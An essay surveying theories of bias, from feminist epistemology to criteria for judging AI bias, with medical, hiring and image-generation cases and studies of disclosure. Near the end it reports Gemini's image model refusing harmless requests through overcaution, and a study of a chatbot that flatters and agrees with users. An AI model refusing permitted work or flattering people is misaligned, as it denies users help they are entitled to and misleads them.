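Anderson's test can also rank two values that both pass it. In her view, one value judgment is more fruitful than another if it leads researchers to a wider range of evidence that could support or undermine any side of a dispute. Her case study is research on divorce. Suppose, with invented figures, that divorce raises the wellbeing of 60% of people by one point and lowers that of the other 40% by one point. The average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. A researcher who believes that one way of life suits everyone may calculate only this average and conclude that divorce is mildly good for people. A researcher who thinks people differ will compare groups and find both effects. The second researcher's study could also have shown that divorce affects everyone alike,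 which would have counted against her own view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bias as limiting but not erroneous if the research it guides avoids clear error and achieves some successes, while rival programmes with different biases achieve others. When biases are limiting in this way, there is reason to keep several programmes going and to object when one bias dominates a field, even if it has not produced any false results.

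Rolin's chapter reports Miriam Solomon's objection that these tests measure whether a value helps research, not whether it is morally right. Bad values have sometimes produced good science, and the reverse has also happened. Audrey Yap adds that prejudice often survives contrary evidence, so a value that could in principle be refuted may still last a long time.

### The critics of feminist epistemology

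Other philosophers and scientists reject feminist epistemology altogether. Among the best known are Susan Haack, Paul Gross and Norman Levitt, and Cassandra Pinnick, Noretta Koertge and Robert Almeder, who edited a volume of criticism in 2003. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their main charge is that feminist epistemologists confuse facts with values and accept only politically welcome conclusions, which leads them to suppress inconvenient truths and promote falsehoods that help their cause. The critics also accuse them of cynically believing that, because everyone else's science is a struggle for power, feminists may as well join in.

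If all claims to knowledge are only moves in a contest for power, as cynics hold, then feminist claims are too, and the theory undermines itself. Haraway warned her own side of this in 1988. The argument is sound against cynics but has less force against the claim that knowledge is situated, which is about how people come to know things. For example, Josephine's experience explains why she thought of her hypothesis, but Karl could confirm the hypothesis by watching the monkeys.

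Critics can also argue that feminists rely on the neutral standards they say do not exist. A review essay in The New York Review of Books observes that feminist arguments appeal to reason and objectivity all the time. Feminists insist that employers should ignore reproductive differences between men and women unless there is evidence that these affect performance at work. Feminist biologists likewise exposed sexist theories by pointing to missing evidence and unsupported assumptions. If ordinary standards are enough to expose these mistakes, it is unclear why anyone needs a special theory of knowledge.

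Defenders answer that they want to improve science by these standards, and that Longino's conditions rule out censorship. Mistakes can also persist for years under good standards when nobody thinks to apply them, as with the dose of Ambien for women. This is a good reply, but it relies on part of the critics' view, that people in different positions can recognise the same evidence. Some early standpoint theorists would not have accepted that.

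Another objection, from Pinnick, is that standpoint theorists offer little evidence for the advantage they claim. The encyclopedia cites work by Rolin and Wylie, who argue that scientists studying the shortage of women in science from a feminist standpoint have produced theories that fit the facts better than other researchers' theories. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from philosophers sympathetic to standpoint theory, and the scientists they compare differ in more than standpoint. Researchers might test for the advantage more directly by asking benefit claimants and officials to predict how long different types of claim will take, then comparing the predictions with the records.

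Haack also objected that feminist epistemologists were praising old stereotypes of women as intuitive and emotional, and Meera Nanda objected that this could help to justify patriarchy. Defenders reply that only a few early writers took this approach, and that it was controversial even then. Anderson, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, is one of these defenders, so its statement that the critics have not engaged with current work may not be impartial.

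Recent debate has focused on what kind of advantage oppression could give. Engqvist borrows a distinction from Natalie Ashton and Robin McKenna. A person's position might affect what evidence she is likely to come across, or it might determine what counts as evidence for her at all. If the second were true, people in different positions could not learn from each other, and nobody outside a group could check its claims. Engqvist finds this too strong and accepts only the first, adding that some non-marginalised groups may have an advantage on some subjects. But then a manager who listened to Henry could learn what Henry knows. Intemann has noted the resulting worry that standpoint theory can seem either obviously false or trivially true.

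The modest version still matters in practice, because managers often do not listen. But it makes the advantage a matter of degree, and oppression can also reduce what people know. Henry's bad school taught him something about unequal chances that Magnus had missed, but presumably left him knowing less about many other things. Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on how race and sex combine raises another problem, since women who face different forms of oppression will not all learn the same things from it. Partly in response to criticism, Hartsock, Harding and Collins moved from claiming a general advantage in knowledge towards claiming a practical one, that research starting from marginal lives is more useful for changing those lives.

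### Kelly on bias and norms

Thomas Kelly, writing from outside feminist philosophy, argues in *Bias* (2022) that objectionable bias is a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. Jyoti Kishore's 2024 review of *Bias* illustrates this with an Uber driver who cancels every booking from a Black woman. The driver systematically departs from a genuine moral norm against discrimination, and a passenger can point this out from her own standpoint.

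Johnson contrasts this with the functional account that she and Antony defend, in which a bias is whatever guides someone to one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. Much of the paradox comes from confusing the two meanings, since it can be true both that nobody escapes bias in Johnson's sense and that bias in Kelly's sense is always a fault. Johnson accepts that her account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones. Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), replies that in many typical cases of bias the evidence settles the answer. For example, an evaluator who ignores a woman's excellent mathematics grades may have all the evidence he needs. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense at all, though statisticians and computer scientists plainly use one.

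Kelly's definition is probably too broad. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and, for both teams equally, always penalises the attacking player when the defender is at fault. His mistakes depart systematically from the rules, yet most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. Kelly discusses similar cases, such as systematic errors in long division, and says his sharpened concept may differ from ordinary usage at the margins.

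The larger difficulty is deciding which norms are genuine. Kelly himself stresses that people's views on a topic affect whom they consider biased about it. Someone convinced that a policy is fair will tend to see its opponents as biased, and the opponents will say the same of them. Self-examination does not help much, since people who look for bias in themselves tend to find none. Norms can also conflict. Kishore mentions developers who deliberately introduce a bias into the training data of a program that allocates health care, to counteract racial bias in society. They depart from the norm of representing the records accurately to meet a norm of fairness. Under Kelly's account, either side can call the other's choice biased, and the account does not by itself determine which norm should take priority.

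### What an answer has to supply for AI

A developer who accepts that every model has biases needs a way to compare two biases for a particular use. The comparison has to rely on evidence that people in different positions can check, because everyone judges from some position.

Johnson's imaginary admissions program, MatGPT, learns from records of which admitted students went on to successful careers in mathematics. Most of them were men, and the program rejects an applicant named Mary. If a university relies on the program, the women it rejects never get the chance to succeed there, so later records won't show that rejecting them was a mistake. The program could be wrong about them for years while its accuracy on admitted students stayed high. By Anderson's test this is a bad bias, whatever anyone thinks about women and mathematics, because it hides the evidence that could correct it. The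 university could admit some of the applicants the program would reject and see how they do. If they did as well as the others, even someone who shared the program's original assumption would have a reason to give it up.

The university could not learn from the experiment what to count as success. A department that counts only research careers may admit different people from one that also counts schoolteaching, and both could run the experiment honestly and keep their own measures. To rank those measures, the university would also need reasons for preferring one purpose to another and would need to hear from people whom its present measure leaves out.

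## Criteria for deciding which biases to fight

Anyone who calls a model biased needs a reason for the standard they apply, just as a mathematics department needs a reason for choosing research careers or schoolteaching as its measure of success. Published research on AI bias rarely gives one. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on AI bias published over ten years at four leading computer science venues. Only 34 defined bias in words. Of the other 155, 61 gave examples of biased output and 94 relied on a formula or a score.

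One of the papers measures gender bias in image search by the difference between the numbers of men and women in the results, which makes an equal split the standard for unbiased results. But the formula doesn't justify using an equal split as the standard in a search for nurses, rather than the ratio of men to women in the profession.

Which biases researchers study seems to depend heavily on what data they can get. In Ghosh and Wilson's review, 151 papers studied gender, 57 race or ethnicity, and 39 age. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 treated it as binary, and researchers often explained that the existing labelled datasets did the same. Very few papers studied caste or people who stutter. The imbalance is large, although the exact proportions depend on the search terms, and Ghosh and Wilson screened only the first 250 results for two of the venues.

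Ghosh and Wilson also object to treating every bias as bad. A flu vaccination program should favour young children and old people by offering them the vaccine first, because flu is more dangerous to them. Writers on AI have proposed three main ways of separating harmful biases from the rest: by whether a bias is unjust, whether it defeats the purpose of the system, or whose power it serves.

### Equity

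*Not all biases are bad* (Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack, 2021), which discusses programs that read medical images, argues that a bias is a problem when it rests on injustice or leads to it. The paper distinguishes inequality from inequity. If one group dies younger because its members enjoy dangerous sports, the groups are unequal, but nobody has wronged anyone. If the cause is dirtier air and water, the difference is an inequity.

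On their account, a difference in health can be distributively unjust because it has an unjust cause, such as poverty, or because society could remedy it but doesn't, even if the cause is innocent, as when someone breaks a leg playing football and gets no treatment. They add relational injustice, which concerns how institutions treat people. A clinic that regards overweight patients as morally weak wrongs them even if its medicine is excellent.

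Both kinds of injustice can get into medical data. Pot and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were more likely to miss malignant breast lesions in women from ethnic minorities or with low incomes. If developers train a program on those images, with the missed cancers labelled as healthy tissue, the program will tend to miss similar cancers. Patients who cannot afford to attend appointments may not appear in the data at all.

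A representative dataset does not guarantee equity. The records might include everyone with a rare disease and still contain too few cases to train a reliable program. Pot and colleagues would call the resulting poor care inequitable if developers could have improved it and did not. They also approve of some deliberate distortions, which they call equitable biases. For example, a developer might include more people from deprived areas than their share of the population. A developer might also train a program that detects skin disease on extra images of dark skin, because some colour contrasts are harder to see on dark skin.

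The clause about failing to act makes this criterion very broad, because developers can nearly always do more about a gap between groups. Pot and colleagues do not specify how much effort or expense justice requires.

People also disagree about what justice is. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophy paper, objects that the dominant accounts of algorithmic bias presuppose egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. Its example is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Among people who attend screening, trained staff detect 90% of serious cases, both in an ethnic group called M and in everyone else. The program detects 97% in group M and 100% in everyone else. Both groups are better off with the program, but it creates a gap between them.

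A strict egalitarian would refuse to use the program. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would use it and perhaps keep improving it for group M. Someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum would see nothing wrong with it. If the program detected only 89% of group M's cases, all three would object, because those patients would get worse care than before.

The paper then considers a harder version of the example, in which members of M are at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of the patients referred to specialists, mainly because many of them have insecure jobs and cannot take time off for screening. With the program, more members of M get referrals, but their share falls to 7.1% because referrals for everyone else rise by a slightly larger percentage. The original gap is unjust, but it is not obvious that the makers of a diagnostic tool are responsible for closing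 it.

The paper concludes that regulators and campaigners should publicly call a program biased only when nobody could reasonably disagree that using it is wrong in at least one respect. This rule seems too strict. The least demanding reasonable theory of justice would always determine the verdict, which favors whoever gains from leaving things as they are. But the example shows that people can agree on all the facts about a program and still disagree about whether it is inequitable. Under Pot and colleagues' criterion, the remaining gap would probably be objectionable if developers could close it, but using the program in the meantime would not be.

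### Removing a bias or compensating for it

In a *Letter to the editor* of the journal that had published the article, Iannessi, Beaumont and Bertrand (2021) agreed with the article that social disadvantage damages health, that the resulting inequalities are unfair, and that AI in radiology can be biased. But they objected to its remedy. They argued that a developer who adjusts data to make it more equitable is acting from political motives, and that radiologists who don't know about the adjustment cannot allow for it. They also warned that balancing the groups a developer has thought of could make the program worse for groups nobody has identified. They thought developers should validate a program on patients similar to those on whom doctors will use it.

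They compare a biased program to a scale that takes five kilograms off the weight of rich patients only, so that doctors diagnose too few of them as overweight. Taking five kilograms off poor patients as well would make the scale treat everyone alike, but wrong for everyone. It is better to correct the error or, if that is impossible, to warn doctors about it. They write that debiasing means removing a bias, not compensating for it. They allow an exception if an adjustment increases the medical benefit to the patient and the radiologist knows about it.

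In a *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, Pot and Prainsack (2021) said they had never proposed oversampling as the default solution, only as appropriate in some very specific cases. They also did not want less accurate programs or worse care for privileged patients. Their main argument was that accuracy has "questions about inclusion and equity already folded into it." Before anyone can say whether a dataset is biased, somebody has to decide whether it should represent a hospital's patients, a city or a country. That choice can determine which of two models is more accurate, as it did for the models tested on a hospital's and a city's mix of patients.

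The scale analogy is a good argument against levelling down, which means making a program worse for the group it serves well until the errors are equal. But Pot and Prainsack also reject levelling down, and the analogy fits oversampling poorly. Adding images of dark skin is more like repairing the scale, because it gives the program more data on patients it serves badly without falsifying anyone's result.

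The distinction between removing a bias and compensating for it is also weak. If nobody can mend the scale, a nurse can compensate by adding five kilograms to every rich patient's reading, which gives the right weight. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, describe the same method for software. Engineers who know how their data are distorted but cannot get better data can build an opposite distortion into the algorithm, so that the system as a whole is unbiased.

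Pot and Prainsack are right that average accuracy depends on whom the average includes, but this does not apply to an individual diagnosis. A tumour is malignant or benign whichever population the hospital chooses to serve, and Iannessi and colleagues rightly insist that a program should diagnose it correctly. For the same reason, their complaint about political motives is weak. A developer's motives for adding images do not affect whether the program then finds more tumours.

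The warning about unidentified groups is reasonable, and developers should test for such groups. The warning is compatible with oversampling, because Iannessi and colleagues' requirement applies to the patients used for validation, while Pot and colleagues' proposal mainly concerns training data. A developer can train a program on extra images of dark skin and then test it on a representative group of patients.

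But that test may be too small to show how the program performs for a minority. Suppose 5% of 1,000 test patients have dark skin and one in ten of those has the disease. That makes only five cases, so missing one more lowers the detection rate for them by 20 percentage points. The developer would have to add more dark-skinned patients to the test as well, and either report their results separately or weight them down to their share of the population.

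Less disagreement remains than the tone of the exchange suggests. Iannessi and colleagues' exception for medical benefit would allow oversampling that helps doctors find disease, provided the doctors know about it. Neither side says what to do when a correction helps one group of patients at another's expense. Iannessi and colleagues mention a benefit to "the patient" without specifying which patient. Pot and Prainsack oppose making anyone's care worse, but do not discuss cases in which improving one group's care would worsen another's.

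### Purpose

Danks and London judge a bias by what the system is for and the norms that apply to its use. They think calling an algorithm biased conveys almost nothing unless the accuser names the standard. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may be unbiased relative to driving there, but it is biased relative to driving across the United States, because it may have taken local habits for general rules. It would be dangerous in Britain, where people drive on the left. They also accept departing from one standard to meet another, as in Kishore's example of a health care program trained on deliberately altered data, because such a program affects who will be healthy in future.

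*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) applies this approach to programs that universities use to predict students' success. Suppose that minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, and that a university measures success by first-year grades. If it uses the predictions to decide whom to admit, it may reject minority students who would have done well later. If it uses them to decide who gets extra tutoring, the same students may receive more help. The same predictions, with the same accuracy, can thus disadvantage minority students in one use and benefit them in the other.

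A program's use also affects which mistakes matter. Holm and colleagues argue that equal AUC between groups is not the right goal for every medical program. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They were responding to research on brain scans that treated unequal AUC as unacceptable bias. In early screening for cardiovascular disease, detecting the same proportion of future strokes in each group may matter most. False alarms matter more when doctors are deciding on an invasive procedure than in screening, because they expose healthy people to the procedure's risks.

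This criterion works well when people agree about the purpose, as they do that a car should not crash. Danks and London acknowledge that people can disagree even about crashes. If a crash is unavoidable, one person may want the car to minimise total deaths, while another may think it can give extra weight to its passengers. Each will regard the other's car as biased. They add that there might be a moral case for favouring passengers if self-driving cars greatly reduced accidents but people would trust them only if they favoured passengers.

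Fazelpour and Danks think that such disagreements are harder to avoid with algorithms than in ordinary politics, where people with different values can sometimes support the same policy. If one university cares slightly more about retaining students and slightly less about cost than another, the two will give their programs different quantities to maximise and so get different programs. Fazelpour and Danks may exaggerate the difficulty, since two different programs could still make the same decision about most students.

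A system's purpose may also be objectionable. A program that helps landlords avoid tenants who might fall behind on rent could do exactly what landlords want and still be bad for tenants.

### Power

Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, use tenant screening to show why they look at power. American screening services score prospective tenants using eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. These records are often of poor quality, and they reflect racial discrimination in housing. Better records would reduce errors, but landlords would still know much more about tenants than tenants know about landlords. Klein and D'Ignazio would prefer systems that serve tenants, who now have no good way to find out whether a landlord has evicted people unfairly or neglected repairs.

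Klein and D'Ignazio's 2024 paper updates their 2020 book *Data Feminism*, whose first two principles are to examine power and to challenge it. Examining power means asking which groups designed a system, for whom, and which groups it disadvantages as a result. The paper gives more attention to economic power than the book did, because corporations had by then come to control most AI research. Companies also decide which subjects are worth collecting data about. Klein and D'Ignazio cite the artist Mimi Ọnụọha's *Library of Missing Datasets*, a work about data that nobody has collected. An audit of existing datasets alone would miss this kind of bias.

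Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that the word "bias" can distract people from questions of power. If a system is described as debiased, they ask "according to whom and for whom?" In 2015, for example, software enforcing Facebook's "real name" policy cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because it did not recognise their names as real. Engineers could have added more Indigenous names to the data. Miceli and colleagues do not object to that, but they also ask who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs the policy at all.

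Bad labels may reflect the client's bias rather than annotators' personal opinions, which many researchers blame. Annotators usually follow a client's instructions and may lose their work if they don't. Those whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour, and one in Venezuela was supplementing a pension worth $1 a month. People in that position are unlikely to dispute the client's categories. But annotators' own views also affect labels. Sap and colleagues found that Americans rating the same posts judged them differently according to their beliefs about race.

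Considering power raises further questions about how to correct bias in face analysis. Miceli and colleagues cite a test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial programs that classify faces by gender were up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. The obvious correction is to train such programs on more dark-skinned faces, but Miceli and colleagues ask where those faces would come from and on what terms. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that efforts to balance datasets have raised concerns about unethical data collection.

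Black people, whom police have often watched and mistreated, might not benefit from software that recognises them more reliably. But inaccurate software is also dangerous, because police may arrest an innocent person if the program often confuses one Black person with another. Examining power reveals both dangers but does not determine which is worse.

Knowing who set a standard is also not enough to tell whether it is good. The manufacturer of the health care program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had far more power than the patients, both when it chose to predict costs and when it helped test a better target. Miceli and colleagues go too far when they say that data never represent an absolute truth, because their own complaint about Facebook depends on the names in question really being the users' names.

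An essay published by the research institute Data & Society notes that people are not equally concerned about all biases, and proposes concentrating on those that continue to harm historically oppressed groups. This gives campaigners a starting point, but it might exclude people with a rare disease, whom Pot and colleagues would include.

### A skin-disease classifier

Suppose a company uses 9,500 images of light skin and 500 of dark skin to train a program to detect skin disease. The program finds 90% of serious cases on light skin and 70% on dark skin. These figures are invented, but Pot and colleagues recommended oversampling to address this problem.

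The company should correct this bias under the equity criterion. It may have few images of dark skin because dark-skinned patients see dermatologists less often, which could itself be unjust. Even if the only problem were that the disease is harder to see on dark skin, the company could do something about it, and not doing so would be inequitable.

The bias also defeats the program's purpose if clinics will use it on all their patients. Danks and London count restricting a system's scope as a legitimate remedy, so the company could sell the program for use on light skin only. If doctors find more than 70% of the cases on dark skin without the program, this restriction would protect patients with dark skin for now. But they would get none of the program's benefits, so the equity criterion would require the company to keep working on it. If doctors used the program to decide whom to operate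 on, the company would have to compare false alarms as well as missed cases.

Someone concerned with power would ask who decided that 500 images were enough, whether the people in any new images had agreed to their use, and whether clinics that treat dark-skinned patients could afford the program. A company might photograph patients in a poor country and sell the improved program only in rich ones. The program's error rates would be equal, but the people who supplied the images would gain nothing.

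All three criteria therefore favour getting more images of dark skin on fair terms. They agree partly because a biopsy can often show whether the program was right, and partly because finding more disease in one group need not harm the other.

Finding as many cases as possible could conflict with giving priority to the worst-served patients. Suppose rebalancing the data raised the detection rate on dark skin from 70% to 85% but lowered the rate on light skin from 90% to 89%. Among 500 serious cases on dark skin and 10,000 on light skin, the program would find 75 more of the first and 100 fewer of the second. A health service with the first aim would keep the old version, while one with the second might switch. Pot and Prainsack, who do not want to reduce anyone's quality of care, would presumably look for a way to avoid the conflict, such as a separate model for each range of skin tones.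 If there were none, their criterion would not determine how many extra missed cases in one group would be acceptable in order to find more in the other.

### A score for job seekers

Austria's public employment service designed an algorithm to predict each job seeker's chance of finding work. According to *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the algorithm put people with a chance of at least 66% in a high group and those below 25% in a low group. Only the people in between received support, because the service expected the high group to find jobs by themselves and thought the low group unlikely to succeed. The algorithm lowered people's scores for being women, having care responsibilities or not being European citizens.

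In *Bias does not equal bias*, Lopez (2021) uses this case to distinguish three types of bias. Technical bias is a mismatch between data and reality that does not come from social inequality, as when a model uses job records from before the Covid pandemic to predict employment after it. Socio-technical bias is a mismatch that does come from structural inequality, which Lopez defines by reference to anti-discrimination law. For example, the service recorded everyone as male or female, although Austrian law recognises other genders. Societal bias occurs when the data correctly show an unjust situation, such as women's lower chances of finding work.

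The typology helps people decide where to act. Engineers can correct the first two types of bias by making the data fit reality better. Data with societal bias already fit reality, and changing them could hide the injustice. But the type of a bias depends on what the data are meant to measure. The bias in Obermeyer and colleagues' cost data is societal if the data are meant to measure spending, and socio-technical if they are meant to measure need. People therefore have to settle a system's purpose before using the typology.

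The three criteria lead to different conclusions about the lower scores for women. Suppose the employment service wants to use a limited budget to get as many people as possible into work. If women have lower chances of finding work, taking this into account makes the predictions more accurate, and the purpose criterion gives no reason to stop doing so, unless the law forbids it. But it does give a reason to question the rule for allocating support. Fazelpour and Danks warn against treating a prediction as if it showed what an intervention would achieve. If a course would raise one person's chance of work from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 55%, the service would gain four times as much by helping the first person, but its rule excludes them.

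By the equity criterion, women's lower chances are unjust if they result from discrimination or an unfair division of care work, and denying women help because of those chances adds to the injustice. However, ignoring gender would not help every woman. Suppose the model lowers women's scores by ten percentage points. A woman who would otherwise have scored 30% gets 20% and loses her support, while one who would have scored 70% gets 60% and gains it. Whether women lose overall depends on how many of them are close to each threshold. It might be better to keep the accurate scores and give the most help to the people with the lowest. Lopez similarly suggests that a system which accurately records unequal chances can serve as an "emancipatory tool of diagnosis".

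Someone who examined power might reject both solutions. They could ask why the service scores unemployed people and not the employers who turn women down, who chose the thresholds of 25% and 66%, and whether job seekers had any say in them. Fazelpour and Danks also think that when a bias is deeply entrenched, it is often right to fix the underlying problem, which here might mean better childcare and less discrimination in hiring. Such changes could take years, and until then the service has to allocate places on its courses somehow. A waiting list or a caseworker's judgment would also favour some job seekers over others.

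## Whether a disclosed bias is better than a hidden one

Some people accept that a correction replaces one bias with another but prefer the new bias because its makers have stated it openly. Once the bias is disclosed, users might allow for it when they read a model's output, other people might contest it, and its makers might have to answer for it.

These uses require different information. If a scale reads five kilograms too low for rich patients, a nurse can correct the reading if she knows the size and direction of the error, but not if she knows only that the scale "may be biased". Iannessi and colleagues had this kind of correction in mind when they asked developers to tell radiologists about any adjustment. Someone who wants to contest a choice needs to know the alternatives. People who want to hold the makers answerable need to know who the makers are, and the makers must have some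 duty to reply.

### What the documents record

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement records why the makers selected the texts, which variety of the language the texts contain, who wrote or spoke them, and who annotated them. Someone choosing a hate speech dataset could read its data statement and learn that nearly all the annotators were white Americans. The same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets of any kind. A datasheet covers who paid for the dataset and why, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, which uses they advise against, and who maintains it.

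Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model's intended uses and its test results, with separate results for different groups of people. The separate results help users most. For example, the invented skin-disease program finds 90% of serious cases on light skin and 70% on dark skin. If one patient in ten has the disease and the program wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, about 1.2% of the light-skinned patients it clears are ill, compared with 3.6% of the dark-skinned patients. A doctor who knows this can order more biopsies for dark-skinned patients whom the program has cleared. She still can't tell which of them are ill, so disclosure is a poor substitute for a program that misses fewer cases.

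Positionality statements come from qualitative research, where researchers describe how they relate to their subject and the people they study. Some mainly list identities. *Addressing ableism in healthcare* describes its lead author as a settler White cis woman in Canada who has experience of disability, and her colleagues as non-disabled. Others state a belief. *The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study of teenagers' dependence on AI, says that its two researchers already thought overuse of technology could be harmful, and that this might have led them to see what they expected.

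*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI positionality statement that Ludovico Conti and Peter Seele proposed in 2025. In it, programmers would set out their assumptions and political biases and tell users about "residual and inherited biases that may skew algorithmic outputs". Conti and Seele are concerned with how developers choose standards as well as whether they apply them evenly. A model card could report that a hiring program is equally accurate for men and women without explaining why its makers defined a good employee as someone who works late.

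### How much developers publish

Murray-Rust and colleagues compare what is public about each layer of a language model, from the training text to the chat window. Developers mostly publish their intentions, in datasheets, model cards and long specifications such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These documents tend to present the intended behaviour as neutral. Less is public about the people involved, and most of that concerns those with little power, such as annotators. Companies reveal little about their own position.

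They also keep most system prompts secret. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything, which can specify the model's values and style. Most platforms instruct their models to conceal it, although outsiders have recovered many. Outsiders also do most of the audits of models' behavior, though some developers report on political bias themselves. These audits matter because models often fail to follow their constitutions. Murray-Rust and colleagues do not count how many developers publish each kind of document, so their comparison shows where the gaps are but not how common they are.

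The documents that do exist may contain little. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people who work on technology, most of them men in companies, and often asked which tasks they considered a chore. The most common answer was the paperwork for releasing a system, which often included model cards. One engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for one product and then had to do them for every other product. Widder also found that colleagues took ethical concerns more seriously when they came with numbers than when they came from someone's own experience. Model cards suit concerns that come with numbers. They have an obvious place for the rate at which software rejects Indigenous names, but not for the objection that Facebook doesn't need a real-name policy.

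### Gemini's images

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot an image generator that could depict people. Users soon got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that the program also appeared to refuse to depict white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that Elon Musk and other critics called the company "woke". Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February.

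The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, an explanation by Raghavan (2024), one of its senior vice presidents. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that Google had intended neither result.

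For the pictures of dog walkers, Google had replaced one standard with another. The request doesn't specify ethnicity, so a varied set of pictures is a reasonable answer, and a set that matches the population of the user's country might be too. The pictures of Nazi soldiers were simply an error, since Raghavan agreed that requests about a particular historical setting should produce accurate pictures.

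A notice that Gemini varied people's ethnicity would have explained the soldiers but not corrected them, and users could already see the mistake. Disclosure would have helped more in ordinary cases. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a woman can't tell whether the company aimed for 30% women or 50%, or had no target. Raghavan's explanation leaves out any such proportions, how the tuning worked, and who approved it. Users learned why the system failed, but not enough to argue about the policy it was supposed to carry out.

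### Whether a warning helps people correct for a bias

Professions such as medicine and finance have relied on disclosure for much longer, usually to address conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested it on 147 students, who played advisers or guessers. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value. Guessers saw the suggestion, looked at the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. In one condition, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and guessers knew this. In the other two, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and guessers knew this in only one of them. The table gives averages over six jars, whose true values averaged $18.16. The figures come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

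| Adviser's interest | Advice | Advice minus adviser's own estimate | Guess | Size of guesser's error | Guesser's earnings per jar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $0.82 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guess, hidden | $20.16 | $3.32 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advice by $4.00. The gap between advice and guess widened by only $2.47, so the guessers did not discount enough to make up for the worse advice. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to underestimate the jars. An average can also be right when individual guesses are far off, as with guesses of $8 and $28 for an $18 jar. The increase in the guessers' errors was statistically significant, while the fall in their earnings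 narrowly missed significance.

Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, or they may feel free to mislead someone who "has been warned". In a second experiment, 261 people estimated house prices. To address some weaknesses of the first experiment, the researchers gave the guessers better information, kept them with the same adviser for four rounds, and had the advisers write out the disclosure by hand. Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion from $236,137 to $255,394, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. This time the guessers discounted the advice significantly, but the effects on earnings were similar.

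Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can lose their reputation, when listeners can punish them, or when a professional norm puts clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments mostly made it obvious when an adviser was lying. In one of them, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. A doctor who takes a drug company's money may sincerely believe in its drug, and patients rarely find out whether another treatment would have worked better. Reputation may still help without disclosure. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

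These results do not transfer neatly to AI. A finished model's answers don't become more exaggerated because its developer publishes a model card. The developer might feel less obliged to reduce a bias after disclosing it, but experiments on students with coin jars are weak evidence about that. Cain and Banker also report that patients feel pressure to follow a doctor's advice after a disclosure, because refusing would look like distrust. People can ignore a chatbot in private, so they may feel less of this pressure.

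The finding that listeners discount too little is more directly relevant. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low one, some that it was random, and some only that its source might have been trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. With so few students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the more specific warnings.

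*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) has since tested warnings on AI itself. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation, stating that they were talking to an AI, that the AI was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and what effects this could have. The label describing the effects slightly lowered people's ratings of the answers' quality, by 0.14 standard deviations. All three labels had at most a limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people, and the two that mentioned sycophancy did not make people feel any less understood or cared for.

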